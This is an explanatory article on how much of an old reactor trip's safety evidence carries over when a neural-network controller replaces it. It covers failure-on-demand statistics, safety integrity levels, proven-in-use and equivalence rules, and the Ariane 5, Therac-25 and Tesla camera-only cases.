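# Reusing earlier safety evidence when a learned controller replaces a conventional safety system

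## The safety function, the old system and the learned replacement

Many dangerous machines have a separate safety system that acts only when something goes wrong. A nuclear reactor has a trip, which drops the control rods and stops the chain reaction. A train has an emergency brake. An airliner has a collision avoidance unit that signals the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers build these systems from simple parts or carefully checked code, and over the years they accumulate evidence that each one works from design analyses, test results and its record in use.

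Some engineers now want to replace such a system with a neural network or another controller that learned its behaviour from data. The plant and the danger stay the same, but the new controller has no track record. Usually the operator, who must persuade a regulator, then has to decide how much of the old system's evidence still counts.

### Demands, failures and safety cases

A *safety function* is an action that must happen when a dangerous condition arises, such as shutting down a reactor whose coolant is getting too hot. A *demand* is one occasion when the function is needed. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its real use.

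A system's pfd depends on the demands it meets in real use. Suppose a trip never misses a slow rise in temperature but misses one fast rise in a hundred. If one demand in ten is fast, the pfd is 0.001. If the plant changes so that half of them are fast, the pfd becomes 0.005, even though the trip is unchanged. Engineers call the distribution of demands and conditions that a system meets in use its *operational profile*. Kuball (2024), in a talk for the power company EDF Energy, described it as a probabilistic model from which testers draw their tests at random. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, said that no method then available could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

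How small the pfd has to be depends on the danger. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical engineering, published a general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, in 1997. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's safety regulator uses it to judge whether a system has cut risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which English law requires. The standard has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For functions that face only rare demands, the software company itemis lists these bands:

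| Level | Average pfd |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, shows how such a number is set in practice. Its primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. A minister told Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults and the hard-wired system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The plant's designers originally required the software to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood reports that the experts who weighed the evidence agreed it supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴, and that a second look at the safety of the whole plant found 10⁻³ was low enough.

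That second look was at the plant's *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Permission to operate also depends on the safety case. According to the ministerial answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the protection software until the operator had made an acceptable case.

In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), regulators and technical bodies from nine countries divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. They want every item of evidence to be logically tied to a specific claim, and they treat the whole demonstration as specific to one system in one environment. This makes it harder to reuse the evidence for a different system.

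### Random and systematic failures

*Random hardware failures*, such as a sticking relay or a drifting sensor, occur in one part at one moment, and engineers can estimate their frequency from the records of many similar parts. A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. Every copy of the system has the fault from the start, and only a change to the design or process will remove it.

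Littlewood argued that probabilities apply to systematic faults as well as to random failures. He granted that a program that fails on some input will normally fail on that input every time, but nobody knows when the next such input will arrive. That uncertainty comes from the world outside the program, and it calls for the same measures of reliability. Others commonly reserve probabilities for random failures. itemis, for example, holds that the pfd bands cover random hardware failures and that IEC 61508 prescribes good development practice for systematic faults instead. Littlewood has the stronger argument. A pfd that leaves out design faults is also not much use to an operator, because the reactor melts whether the failure was random or systematic.

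A neural network's wrong outputs are systematic failures because, once training has stopped, the same input gives the same output every time and in every copy. Installing three identical copies therefore protects against a broken processor but not against an error that all three share. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes software reliability as the chance that normal operation hits a defective region of the input space. The description fits a network equally well, although a network's defective regions are much harder to locate.

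### An overtemperature trip and its proposed replacement

An imaginary reactor has an overtemperature trip called A. Three sensors measure the coolant temperature, and an electronic comparator for each sensor checks the reading against a fixed setpoint. When at least two readings exceed the setpoint, a relay opens and the control rods fall. A is thirty years old, has had about one real demand a year and has never failed on one. The claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) in its safety case is 10⁻³.

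The operator proposes to replace A with B, a neural network. B reads the same three temperatures, along with pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux, and outputs either "trip" or "do not trip". The sensors, the relay, the rods and the safety function stay the same.

B is a *learned controller*, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error rather than from a written design. It is a network that computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the network's layout, but a training program sets the coefficients, or weights, by adjusting them over many simulated plant events until the network's outputs match the correct ones.

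An inspector can find out when A will trip by reading the setpoint on a drawing and checking the comparator against it. For ordinary software, the inspector can read the code, which the Regulator Task Force calls the most accurate available description of how the software behaves. B's code only multiplies numbers, and it would look the same if the network never tripped. The weights determine when B trips, but there may be thousands of them, and no single weight means anything to a reader.

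*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) concludes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, so assurance has to rely more on evidence from operation. It uses the example of self-driving cars, for which it found that the ability to prove a learned design correct was still lacking despite intense research. The Regulator Task Force's 2026 edition states that the common positions still apply to machine learning.

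Why would anyone want B, then? Part of the answer applies to any digital upgrade. The NRC, the nuclear regulator of the United States, lists fault tolerance, self-testing, signal validation and diagnostics among the advantages that lead plants to replace analog equipment, and warns in the same passage that digital systems may fail in different ways. (How many of the dangerous failures those self-tests detect in time is the system's *diagnostic coverage*.)

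A neural network can detect patterns across several signals at once, so the learned system, B, might trip earlier in a fast event, or keep the plant running through a harmless one that would make the conventional system, A, shut it down. In other fields, no conventional design does the job. For example, nobody has managed to write rules that reliably find a pedestrian in a camera image.

These benefits come with complexity. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) gives its inspectors, complex systems are more vulnerable to systematic failure, and the operator should justify the need for a computer-based safety system at all.

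### How many failure-free demands it takes

The most direct evidence about B would come from running it. Suppose engineers put B through *n* simulated demands and it trips on every one. If its true pfd were *q*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a pfd of 0.001 this chance shrinks to 1% when

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603.

About 4,600 failure-free demands therefore give 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this means only that a system with a pfd worse than 10⁻³ would have had less than a 1% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics and a belief about the pfd from before the test.

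For small *q* and confidence 1 − α, the sum simplifies to *n* ≈ ln(1/α)/*q*. At a pfd of 10⁻³, raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of demands by only half, from 4,600 to 6,900. Lowering the claimed pfd by a factor of ten requires ten times as many demands. At 99% confidence, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000, which the Regulator Task Force rounds to the order of 50,000.

Engineers have done this for a real reactor. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the Sizewell B software went through 5,000 simulated demands in support of the 10⁻³ claim. Littlewood seems to give the number as 46,000, but 5,000 fits the plant's final claim. The testing behind the experts' original judgement was also intensive, but Littlewood notes that it did not represent operational demands statistically, so nobody could derive a pfd directly from it.

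The sum holds only under certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo take theirs from IEC 61508:

- The tests have the same distribution as the demands in real operation.
- One test run does not influence another.
- The testers notice every failure.
- There are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails.

Reactor trips suit this scheme unusually well because the system resets after each trip, and failures are easy to spot because the right response to a simulated demand is always to trip. Matching the distribution of demands is harder, because someone must list the events that could cause a demand, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, estimate how often each one happens, and simulate its effect on temperatures, pressures and flows.

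After a failure, the engineers must correct the software and start again from zero. Littlewood recommended treating a program as new after any fix, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The obvious fix for B is to retrain it, which can change every weight in the network.

The same calculation for A's own record of thirty demands without a failure gives a 99% upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/30), or about 0.14, so thirty years of perfect service are not enough on their own to place A in SIL 1. The 10⁻³ in its safety case must come mostly from failure data for relays and sensors, periodic tests, and a design so simple that people are willing to believe it is right. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observed that certifiers of hardware had traditionally counted only physical failures and left out design faults. According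 to the paper, this was sometimes reasonable because one could plausibly argue that a simple design was almost certainly correct, an argument that would be hard to make for B.

### Where testing gives out

Running 4,600 simulated demands is laborious but possible. Other systems need failure rates that no test campaign can reach. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and an observer who brings no earlier belief about it. The chance that it survives a further *t* hours is then

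*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of completing another thousand. Civil aviation calls for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion, which would take about 114,000 years with one system and more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

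ONR's guide gives 10⁻⁴ as the lowest probability of failure on demand that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The Regulator Task Force wants "extreme caution" towards any claim below that.

The observer could start with some belief about the system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but will test for only a thousand. So short a test hardly changes the estimate, so that person must already believe the million-hour figure before testing, and that belief needs a scientific foundation.

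Littlewood and Strigini were not encouraging about arguments from past success. Suppose a development method has produced *n* good products out of *n*. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one will also be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. Even this result holds only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance between pieces of software. The old system's evidence is attractive because it already exists, is paid for and concerns the same job in the same plant, but the learned replacement's design has almost nothing in common with the old one.

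It is also not always clear what "no worse than before" means. Littlewood and Strigini's example was a new alarm for human operators. Its effect on risk depends on missed alarms, false alarms and how the operators have learned to respond, so the comparison is easy only if the new model behaves almost exactly like the old one. Regulators may still ask for it. The Regulator Task Force's recommended practices allow for a requirement that replacement software have a reliability target at least as good as the old system's.

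That target would be 10⁻³ for B. Suppose the operator has run 2,000 simulated demands on B without a failure, which gives a 99% upper bound of about 0.0023. The operator cannot argue that B is *proven in use*, meaning that a record of safe service supports it, because B has never been in service. The operator does have thirty years of files on A, from the same plant and the same kinds of demand. What may the operator claim for B on its first day?

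## What each item of old evidence is about, and whether it survives

The operator's files on A cover more than A itself. Some describe the reactor, some describe the relay and the rods, and the rest describe the comparators that B would replace. The operator has to separate these three groups of files before claiming anything for B.

Engineers usually define reliability as the ability to perform a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) writes it as a function *r*(*d*, *p*, *u*, *m*, *c*) of a system's design, production, usage, maintenance and later changes. A's thirty clean years reflect all five. Replacing A with B changes the design, production and maintenance, leaves usage mostly the same, and loses the small corrections made to A over those thirty years.

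### Sorting the files

| Old evidence | What it is about | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Accident analyses, log of demands | The reactor | Survives |
| Measurements of heat, radiation and electrical noise; list of events that cause demands | The environment and the operational profile | Needs a check |
| Failure data for the relay and rods | Parts that stay and do the same job | Survives |
| Failure data for the sensors | Parts that stay but serve a different controller | Needs a check |
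| Drawings, comparator tests, development records | A's design | Lapses |
| Thirty demands without a failure | A, in this plant | Lapses unless something links B to A |

The log of demands gives the operator a good estimate of the demand rate. Multiplying that rate by the pfd gives roughly how often the reactor overheats with no trip. If demands arrive independently, thirty of them in thirty years put the true rate between about 0.7 and 1.4 a year, with 95% confidence. The operator could conclude from the same thirty demands only that A's pfd was below 0.14.

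The environment needs a check because B's processor may fail in conditions that A's comparator withstands, even though the cabinet will be as hot and as electrically noisy as before. The old operational profile is accurate, but it leaves out much of what B's output depends on. A acts on temperature alone, so engineers could describe a demand by its temperature curve. B also reads other signals, so two demands with the same temperature curve may test it quite differently.

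The relay and the rods receive the same command as before, so their failure data carry over. The sensor evidence is harder to reuse. A little noise in a reading far below the setpoint doesn't affect A, but B's output may depend on small differences between sensors or on how fast a reading rises, and the old calibration records may not cover either. The pressure, flow and flux instruments also have records, but from when they were used for other purposes.

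The parts that are kept can still fail, and their failures count towards the new system's pfd. Suppose A's pfd of 10⁻³ covers the whole chain from sensor to rod, and the sensors, relay and rods account for 7 × 10⁻⁴ of it. For the chain to be no worse with B in it, the network's own pfd can be at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. Showing that with 99% confidence would take about 15,350 simulated demands without a failure, compared with 4,600 for a pfd of 10⁻³.

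A's drawings and comparator tests no longer apply because the comparators are gone. The setpoint calculation is worth keeping. It bases the setpoint on the temperature that damages the fuel, the time the rods take to fall and the expected sensor error. The setpoint itself is specific to A, but the reasoning behind it is about the reactor, and B's developers need that reasoning to decide which simulated events should end in a trip.

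That leaves the thirty demands on which A worked. Standards set conditions on when a service record counts, but even a record that meets them is evidence about A. It can support a claim about B only through an argument that ties B's pfd to A's. If the plant logged all the signals that B reads, engineers can also replay the demands to B as tests. Because these are real events, they are valuable for checking the simulator, but there are only thirty of them.

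### What a transfer has to assume

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied replacing a one-off system with a supposedly better one, and gave nuclear protection systems as a typical example. They considered the old and new systems arguably similar enough to compare if the required function and the operating environment stay the same. A transfer also requires a justified link between the two failure probabilities, and the new system's failures must be as easy to notice as the old one's. All four premises are doubtful for B.

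A and B would have different required functions, because the hope is that B would keep the plant running through harmless events. A must trip whenever the coolant is hotter than the setpoint, while B would trip only when the coolant is that hot and the event is dangerous. An operator who wants to use A's evidence could require B to trip whenever A would, and also on any other danger B detects. That would restore the premise but give up the extra running time.

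The operational profile stays the same only if people keep running the plant the same way. If B trips earlier in fast events, there will be pressure to run the reactor hotter, with less margin, and the demands will change.

The no-worse-than claim that links the failure probabilities needs justification. Littlewood and colleagues discussed several situations in which such a belief would be natural. The new software may be the old software with a bug fixed, or with added checks or a monitoring channel. Analysts may also have compared both programs with a formal specification and found that the new one fails less often. B doesn't fit the first two situations because it is not a modified version of A. The comparison could apply in principle, but it would need a complete formal statement of when the reactor should trip and tools that can analyse the network. Littlewood and colleagues knew of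 no case in which anyone had quantified such a belief.

B's failures can be harder to see than A's, so B could build up an apparently clean record that contains failures. When A fails on a demand, the temperature climbs past the setpoint and the rods stay up, so anyone in the control room can see that something is wrong. If B is allowed to ride through harmless events and does not trip, it may have failed, or it may have classified the event correctly. If the temperature then falls by itself, nobody may ever find out which. Periodic tests can also miss defects in B. Any test of the trip will reveal a stuck relay, but a test will reveal a defective region of the network's input space only if it uses an input from that region.

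### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose a technician leaves a valve half closed after maintenance and the coolant slowly overheats. A trips because it acts on the temperature, whatever has raised it, so it doesn't matter that no analyst had ever listed a half-closed valve as a cause of demands. B learned from simulated events that the engineers took from the analysts' list, so it may or may not trip.

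A was meeting a requirement that isn't in any document. Littlewood and colleagues use the term *system design fault* for a component specification that misrepresents what the system needs from the component. They point out that a new component can be more reliable than the old one when judged against its specification and still make the system less reliable. Testing B against its specification won't reveal the fault, because the testers use that same specification to decide which outputs are correct.

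The operator can look for unwritten requirements in A's history, starting with trips that surprised the analysts or were traced to a maintenance error or a broken instrument. For each one, engineers can check whether B's specification would have required a trip.

### Ariane 5: the same software on a different flight

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The fault lay in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), this unit was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

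One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

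Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number in the alignment software that depended on this velocity became too large for its 16 bits, and the resulting error shut down the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, the identical active unit. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

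The evidence about the design carried over fully here because the design was the same, but the evidence about the environment did not carry over. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed physical limits or a large margin made them safe. On Ariane 4's trajectory, that variable could not reach the limit, so Ariane 4's flights without this failure were evidence about its trajectory as much as about its software.

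The Board concluded that a ground test feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals from the planned Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran that test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 the project also decided to keep the real units out of its full flight simulations, partly because they were considered already qualified. Littlewood and colleagues treat flight 501 as the reverse of a replacement, because the system stayed the same while its environment changed, and the new environment was wrongly believed to be no worse than the old one.

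### Therac-25: software that relied on interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

AECL and a French partner had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer for convenience to machines that already worked without one. Both models kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent unsafe operation, and the Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and did not duplicate all of the hardware protection. The new software grew out of the Therac-6 software and shared some routines with the Therac-20, but AECL's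 quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the shared Therac-20 routines.

In 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. AECL left out remaining software errors, claiming that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It did include the event "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

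After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that they had linked to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The error had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the interlocks prevented harm. The absence of injuries was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without all of the interlocks, so a program that had been a convenience now had to keep patients safe.

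Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself. They also recommended that engineers record the reasons for design decisions so that later modifications do not accidentally undo those decisions.

A's record could have the same flaw. Suppose the reactor also has a high-pressure trip, and overheating usually sets off both trips within a second of each other. The rods fall whether or not A works. The pressure trip may have caused some of the thirty successes credited to A, and the operator would have to check the logs for each trip signal to find out.

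### Tesla: new tests for the part that changed

In spring 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to its Model 3 and Model Y cars and relied on cameras for automatic emergency braking. A neural network took over some functions that had used radar. The old system already combined radar with cameras, so Tesla did not simply replace a conventional system with a learned one. The organisations that rate cars still had to decide whether their earlier results applied to the cars without radar.

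The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, removed the marks on its website for forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two emergency braking functions, but only for cars built from 27 April. The Drive, a motoring site, reported that the agency split the 2021 models into an "Earlier Release" and a "Later Release".

Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, withdrew its Top Safety Pick+ award from the camera-only cars but kept it for cars with radar. Consumer Reports, which tests products, withdrew its Top Pick status from the Model 3. Krisher wrote that the Model Y lost this status too. That seems to be a mistake, because only a recommended car can be a Top Pick, and the Model Y was not recommended,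 according to ABC17 News' *Tesla Model 3 loses key Consumer Reports rankings*.

These decisions were made because the new system had no test results yet, not because it had failed a test. According to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*, NHTSA explained that it shows a feature as available only when it has verified the technology itself or the manufacturer reports that the technology meets the agency's criteria.

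IIHS tested a camera-only Model 3 in June. The car earned the same ratings as the radar version: "superior", the top rating, for avoiding other vehicles, and "advanced", the next one down, for avoiding pedestrians. IIHS restored its award and Consumer Reports restored its Top Pick on the same day, while NHTSA's marks for collision warning and emergency braking were still missing. In December IIHS (2021) rated the camera-only Model Y superior in both tests, and gave the Model 3 the same ratings after a software update.

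The IIHS award also depends on crash tests and headlights. The June evaluations that restored the award to the Model 3 covered only collision warning and braking, which suggests that IIHS kept its earlier results for the unchanged parts. The operator could likewise keep the earlier results for the relay and the rods.

But a retest provides evidence only about the properties it measures. Drivers later complained that their cars braked for no apparent reason while cruise control or Tesla's Autopilot was on, and in February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the move to cameras alone in mid-2021. The agency identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action. It treated the problem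 as separate from automatic emergency braking, so the complaints do not contradict the IIHS ratings. A test that puts an obstacle in front of the car cannot measure whether the car brakes on an empty road.

### Tracing a change through the safety case

IIHS had only a few results to sort, but a reactor's safety case may contain thousands of linked claims, so engineers need a systematic way to find the ones a change affects. In *change impact analysis*, they start from the part that changed and follow the links to every claim that depends on it.

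Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, formally represent a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top. Below it, a *strategy* breaks the claim into smaller ones, chosen so that if they all hold, the main claim should too. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom, and separate notes record assumptions and context.

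One of their examples is the claim that whenever a system raises an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. The engineers test a model of the system with a *model checker*, a program that searches the model's possible behaviour for violations of a formal specification. Three smaller claims support the main one:

- The specification correctly expresses what the engineers meant.
- The model checker found no violations.
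- A clean result from the model checker means that there are no violations.

If the engineers then change the model, the clean result is out of date, and the main claim loses its support until they run the checker again. As long as the requirement stays the same, the expert opinion can still support the claim about the specification.

Murphy and colleagues extend this analysis to families of products. A product with *n* optional features can exist in up to 2ⁿ versions, which soon becomes too many to analyse separately. Their method works out how a change affects the safety cases of all the versions at once, and they demonstrate it on a family of medical devices.

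In the reactor's safety case, the claim that an overheating reactor shuts down with a pfd of 10⁻³ depends on claims about the sensors, the comparators, the relay and the rods. Removing the comparators leaves the claim about them unsupported, and therefore the 10⁻³ claim too. The claims about the relay and rods are still supported. The claim about the sensors probably has a context note that the readings will be compared with a fixed setpoint. That is no longer true, so an engineer must review the claim.

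The analysis can follow only the links that someone has written down. Murphy and colleagues describe a standard form of argument for a claim about every member of a set *S*. The engineers divide the set into parts *X*₁ to *X*ₙ and argue for each part separately, which is sound only if the parts cover the whole set:

*S* ⊆ *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂ ∪ … ∪ *X*ₙ.

For the reactor, *S* is every event that can overheat the coolant, and the parts are the events on the analysts' list. The half-closed valve is in *S* but not in any of the parts. System A still tripped because it acted on the temperature. With system B, this omission invalidates the argument. Tracing the change through the safety case will not reveal the omission, because the safety case makes no claim about the valve.

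Someone has to find such gaps by other means. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values supplied by the equipment. The operator would need to do the same for A while the people who maintain it are still there to ask.

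## How standards and regulators treat earlier service history

Standards and regulators partly determine how much weight the operator can give A's record. Industrial safety standards accept a service record as evidence only for the component it describes. Railway rules allow the old system's level of safety to be used as the target for a new one. American law allows a medical device to be sold if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These rules were not designed for learned controllers, and they would lead to quite different conclusions about B.

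### Proven in use

IEC 61508 normally expects manufacturers to develop safety equipment by methods that keep design faults out. Plant engineers sometimes want to install an instrument they have used for years but nobody has assessed against the standard. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), they may do so only if the instrument is proven in use or has a history of "prior use". Prior use is the corresponding idea in IEC 61511, the standard for process plants such as refineries. *Prior use*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, bases the idea on verifiable data from very similar applications.

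The concession covers only design faults and other systematic causes of failure. In Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, the equipment maker reprints an explanation that IEC gave in 2005. A service record cannot replace the standard's limits on hardware architecture, its calculation of random hardware failures, or its rules for what the system does after detecting a fault. The record itself must also meet several conditions:

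- The earlier conditions of use are the same as the new ones, or sufficiently close.
- If they differ in any way, analysis and tests show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety integrity level.
- The failure rates have a sound statistical basis, and the users collected failure data adequately.
- The assessment takes account of the component's complexity, the novelty of its design, its share of the risk reduction and the consequences of its failure.

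Specialists differ on how strict IEC 61508 is about earlier service history. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, read it as accepting only evidence about an identical system under identical conditions. The 2005 explanation is less strict about the conditions of use, although any difference calls for more analysis and testing. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, complained that the software part of the 2010 edition requires only "sufficiently similar" use.

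The softer reading does not help the operator, because it relaxes only the requirements on conditions of use. B is a different component from A, so A's thirty years of service cannot make B proven in use. The relay could qualify, but the sensors would need the extra analysis and testing, because supplying data to a neural network is a new use for them.

In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), a message to a system safety mailing list, Andy Loebl recalled having to evaluate a company's argument that its software suited new nuclear power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. He was working for the American nuclear regulator at the time, between 2008 and 2010.

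### How long the record has to be

Probabilities can describe design faults as well as random ones, as Littlewood argued, but calculating them from a service record takes a model of how the failures arrive. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, provide one. They treat software as a fixed function of everything it has received so far. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs, the output is

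*y*ₙ = *F*(*x*ₙ, *x*ₙ₋₁, …, *x*₁).

Some input histories lead to wrong outputs, and the environment decides which histories occur.

Now count the failures from each fault separately and add the counts together. A theorem that Grigelionis proved in 1963 shows that the total approaches a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently and at a constant average rate λ. This holds if each fault rarely shows itself, the faults act independently, and the influence of the environment does not change over time. The chance of no failure in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*), and the failure-free time needed for confidence 1 − α in a rate below λ is

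*T* = ln(1/α)/λ.

This is the earlier formula for demands, with hours in their place. For safety functions that face frequent demands or run continuously, IEC 61508 defines its levels by dangerous failures per hour, which leads to these figures:

| Level | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
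| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

Ladkin gives the same hours for SIL 1 and SIL 2 but attaches confidences of 90% and 95% to them. According to the formula, the correct confidences for those hours are 95% and 99%.

Schäbe and Braband turn the theorem's assumptions into requirements for the service record. Every unit must work in a similar environment that is typical of the component's use. Users must be able to observe every failure, and must record each failure and how long each unit was in service. All the units must be similar, and Schäbe and Braband conclude that fixing a bug usually makes a component a different one.

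One estimate, based on rough assumptions about use, is that Therac-25 machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first accident. Even if each treatment is counted as an hour, that is about a sixth of the hours of operation SIL 1 requires, and real treatments were shorter. Ariane 4's 116 flights, at about an hour each, fall even further short.

Standards sometimes accept less operating experience than the statistics would require. Schäbe and Braband quote the 2003 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, which recommended a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4. It also recommended at least two years' experience with different equipment, a safety analysis and records of even minor changes. A million hours without a failure supports only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the SIL 3 limit,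 so the safety analysis would have to provide the remaining evidence.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a proven-in-use clause. It requires a component's definition and conditions of use to be identical, or very nearly identical, to those of a component already in service. For ASIL D, the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, the clause sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ observable incidents per hour and requires only 70% confidence. Meeting this target at that confidence takes ln(1/0.3)/10⁻⁹, or about 1.2 billion, hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would accumulate this in three years.

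No reactor protection system has a fleet like that. If a hundred identical reactors installed B and each had one demand a year, the 4,600 demands needed to show a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence would take 46 years. All hundred copies of B would have to keep the same weights throughout, because retraining makes B a different component. The assumption of independent failures would also need checking, because a drifting flow sensor, for example, could cause B to fail on every demand until someone repaired the sensor.

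### Globally at least equivalent

French railway engineers use a different test, called GAME or GAMAB after the French for "globally at least equivalent" and "globally at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The comparison covers total risk, so a new system may handle one hazard worse if it reduces the risk from others enough to compensate.

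Suppose A misses one demand in a thousand, whether the temperature rises slowly or fast. B misses 15 slow rises in ten thousand but only one fast rise in ten thousand. If half the demands are fast, B's pfd is

0.5 × 0.0015 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.0008,

which is better than A's 0.001. If only a tenth are fast, B's pfd is 0.00136 and it fails the comparison. The result depends on the operational profile, so a sound comparison needs good evidence about demands even if the evidence about both systems is perfect.

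European Union Regulation 402/2013, on assessing the risk of changes to railways, allows a company to justify a change by following a recognised code of practice, by comparison with an existing *reference system*, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system.

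If the reference system passes, the company can take safety requirements for the new system from the reference system's safety analyses and records. Wherever the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two methods.

This rule would make more use of A's files than "proven in use" does. A's safety analyses and its pfd of 10⁻³ would set B's requirements, but they are not evidence that B meets them. The whole network counts as a deviation, so the operator would have to estimate its risk directly, which again requires simulated demands. A might not qualify as a reference, since a thirty-year-old design may not meet today's requirements.

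Salako and colleagues treat "proven in use" and "global equivalence" as versions of the argument that the new situation is no worse than the old, and they express that argument in terms of probability.

### Substantial equivalence and the 510(k) route

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that need a review before sale in the United States under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer names a *predicate*, a similar device already legally marketed, and the FDA decides whether the new device is *substantially equivalent* to it. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

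If reactor trips were medical devices, B would probably have the same intended use as A. But its technology is different and would raise questions that A never did, such as whether B's training data included a half-closed valve. On a strict reading of the test, B would fail for that reason.

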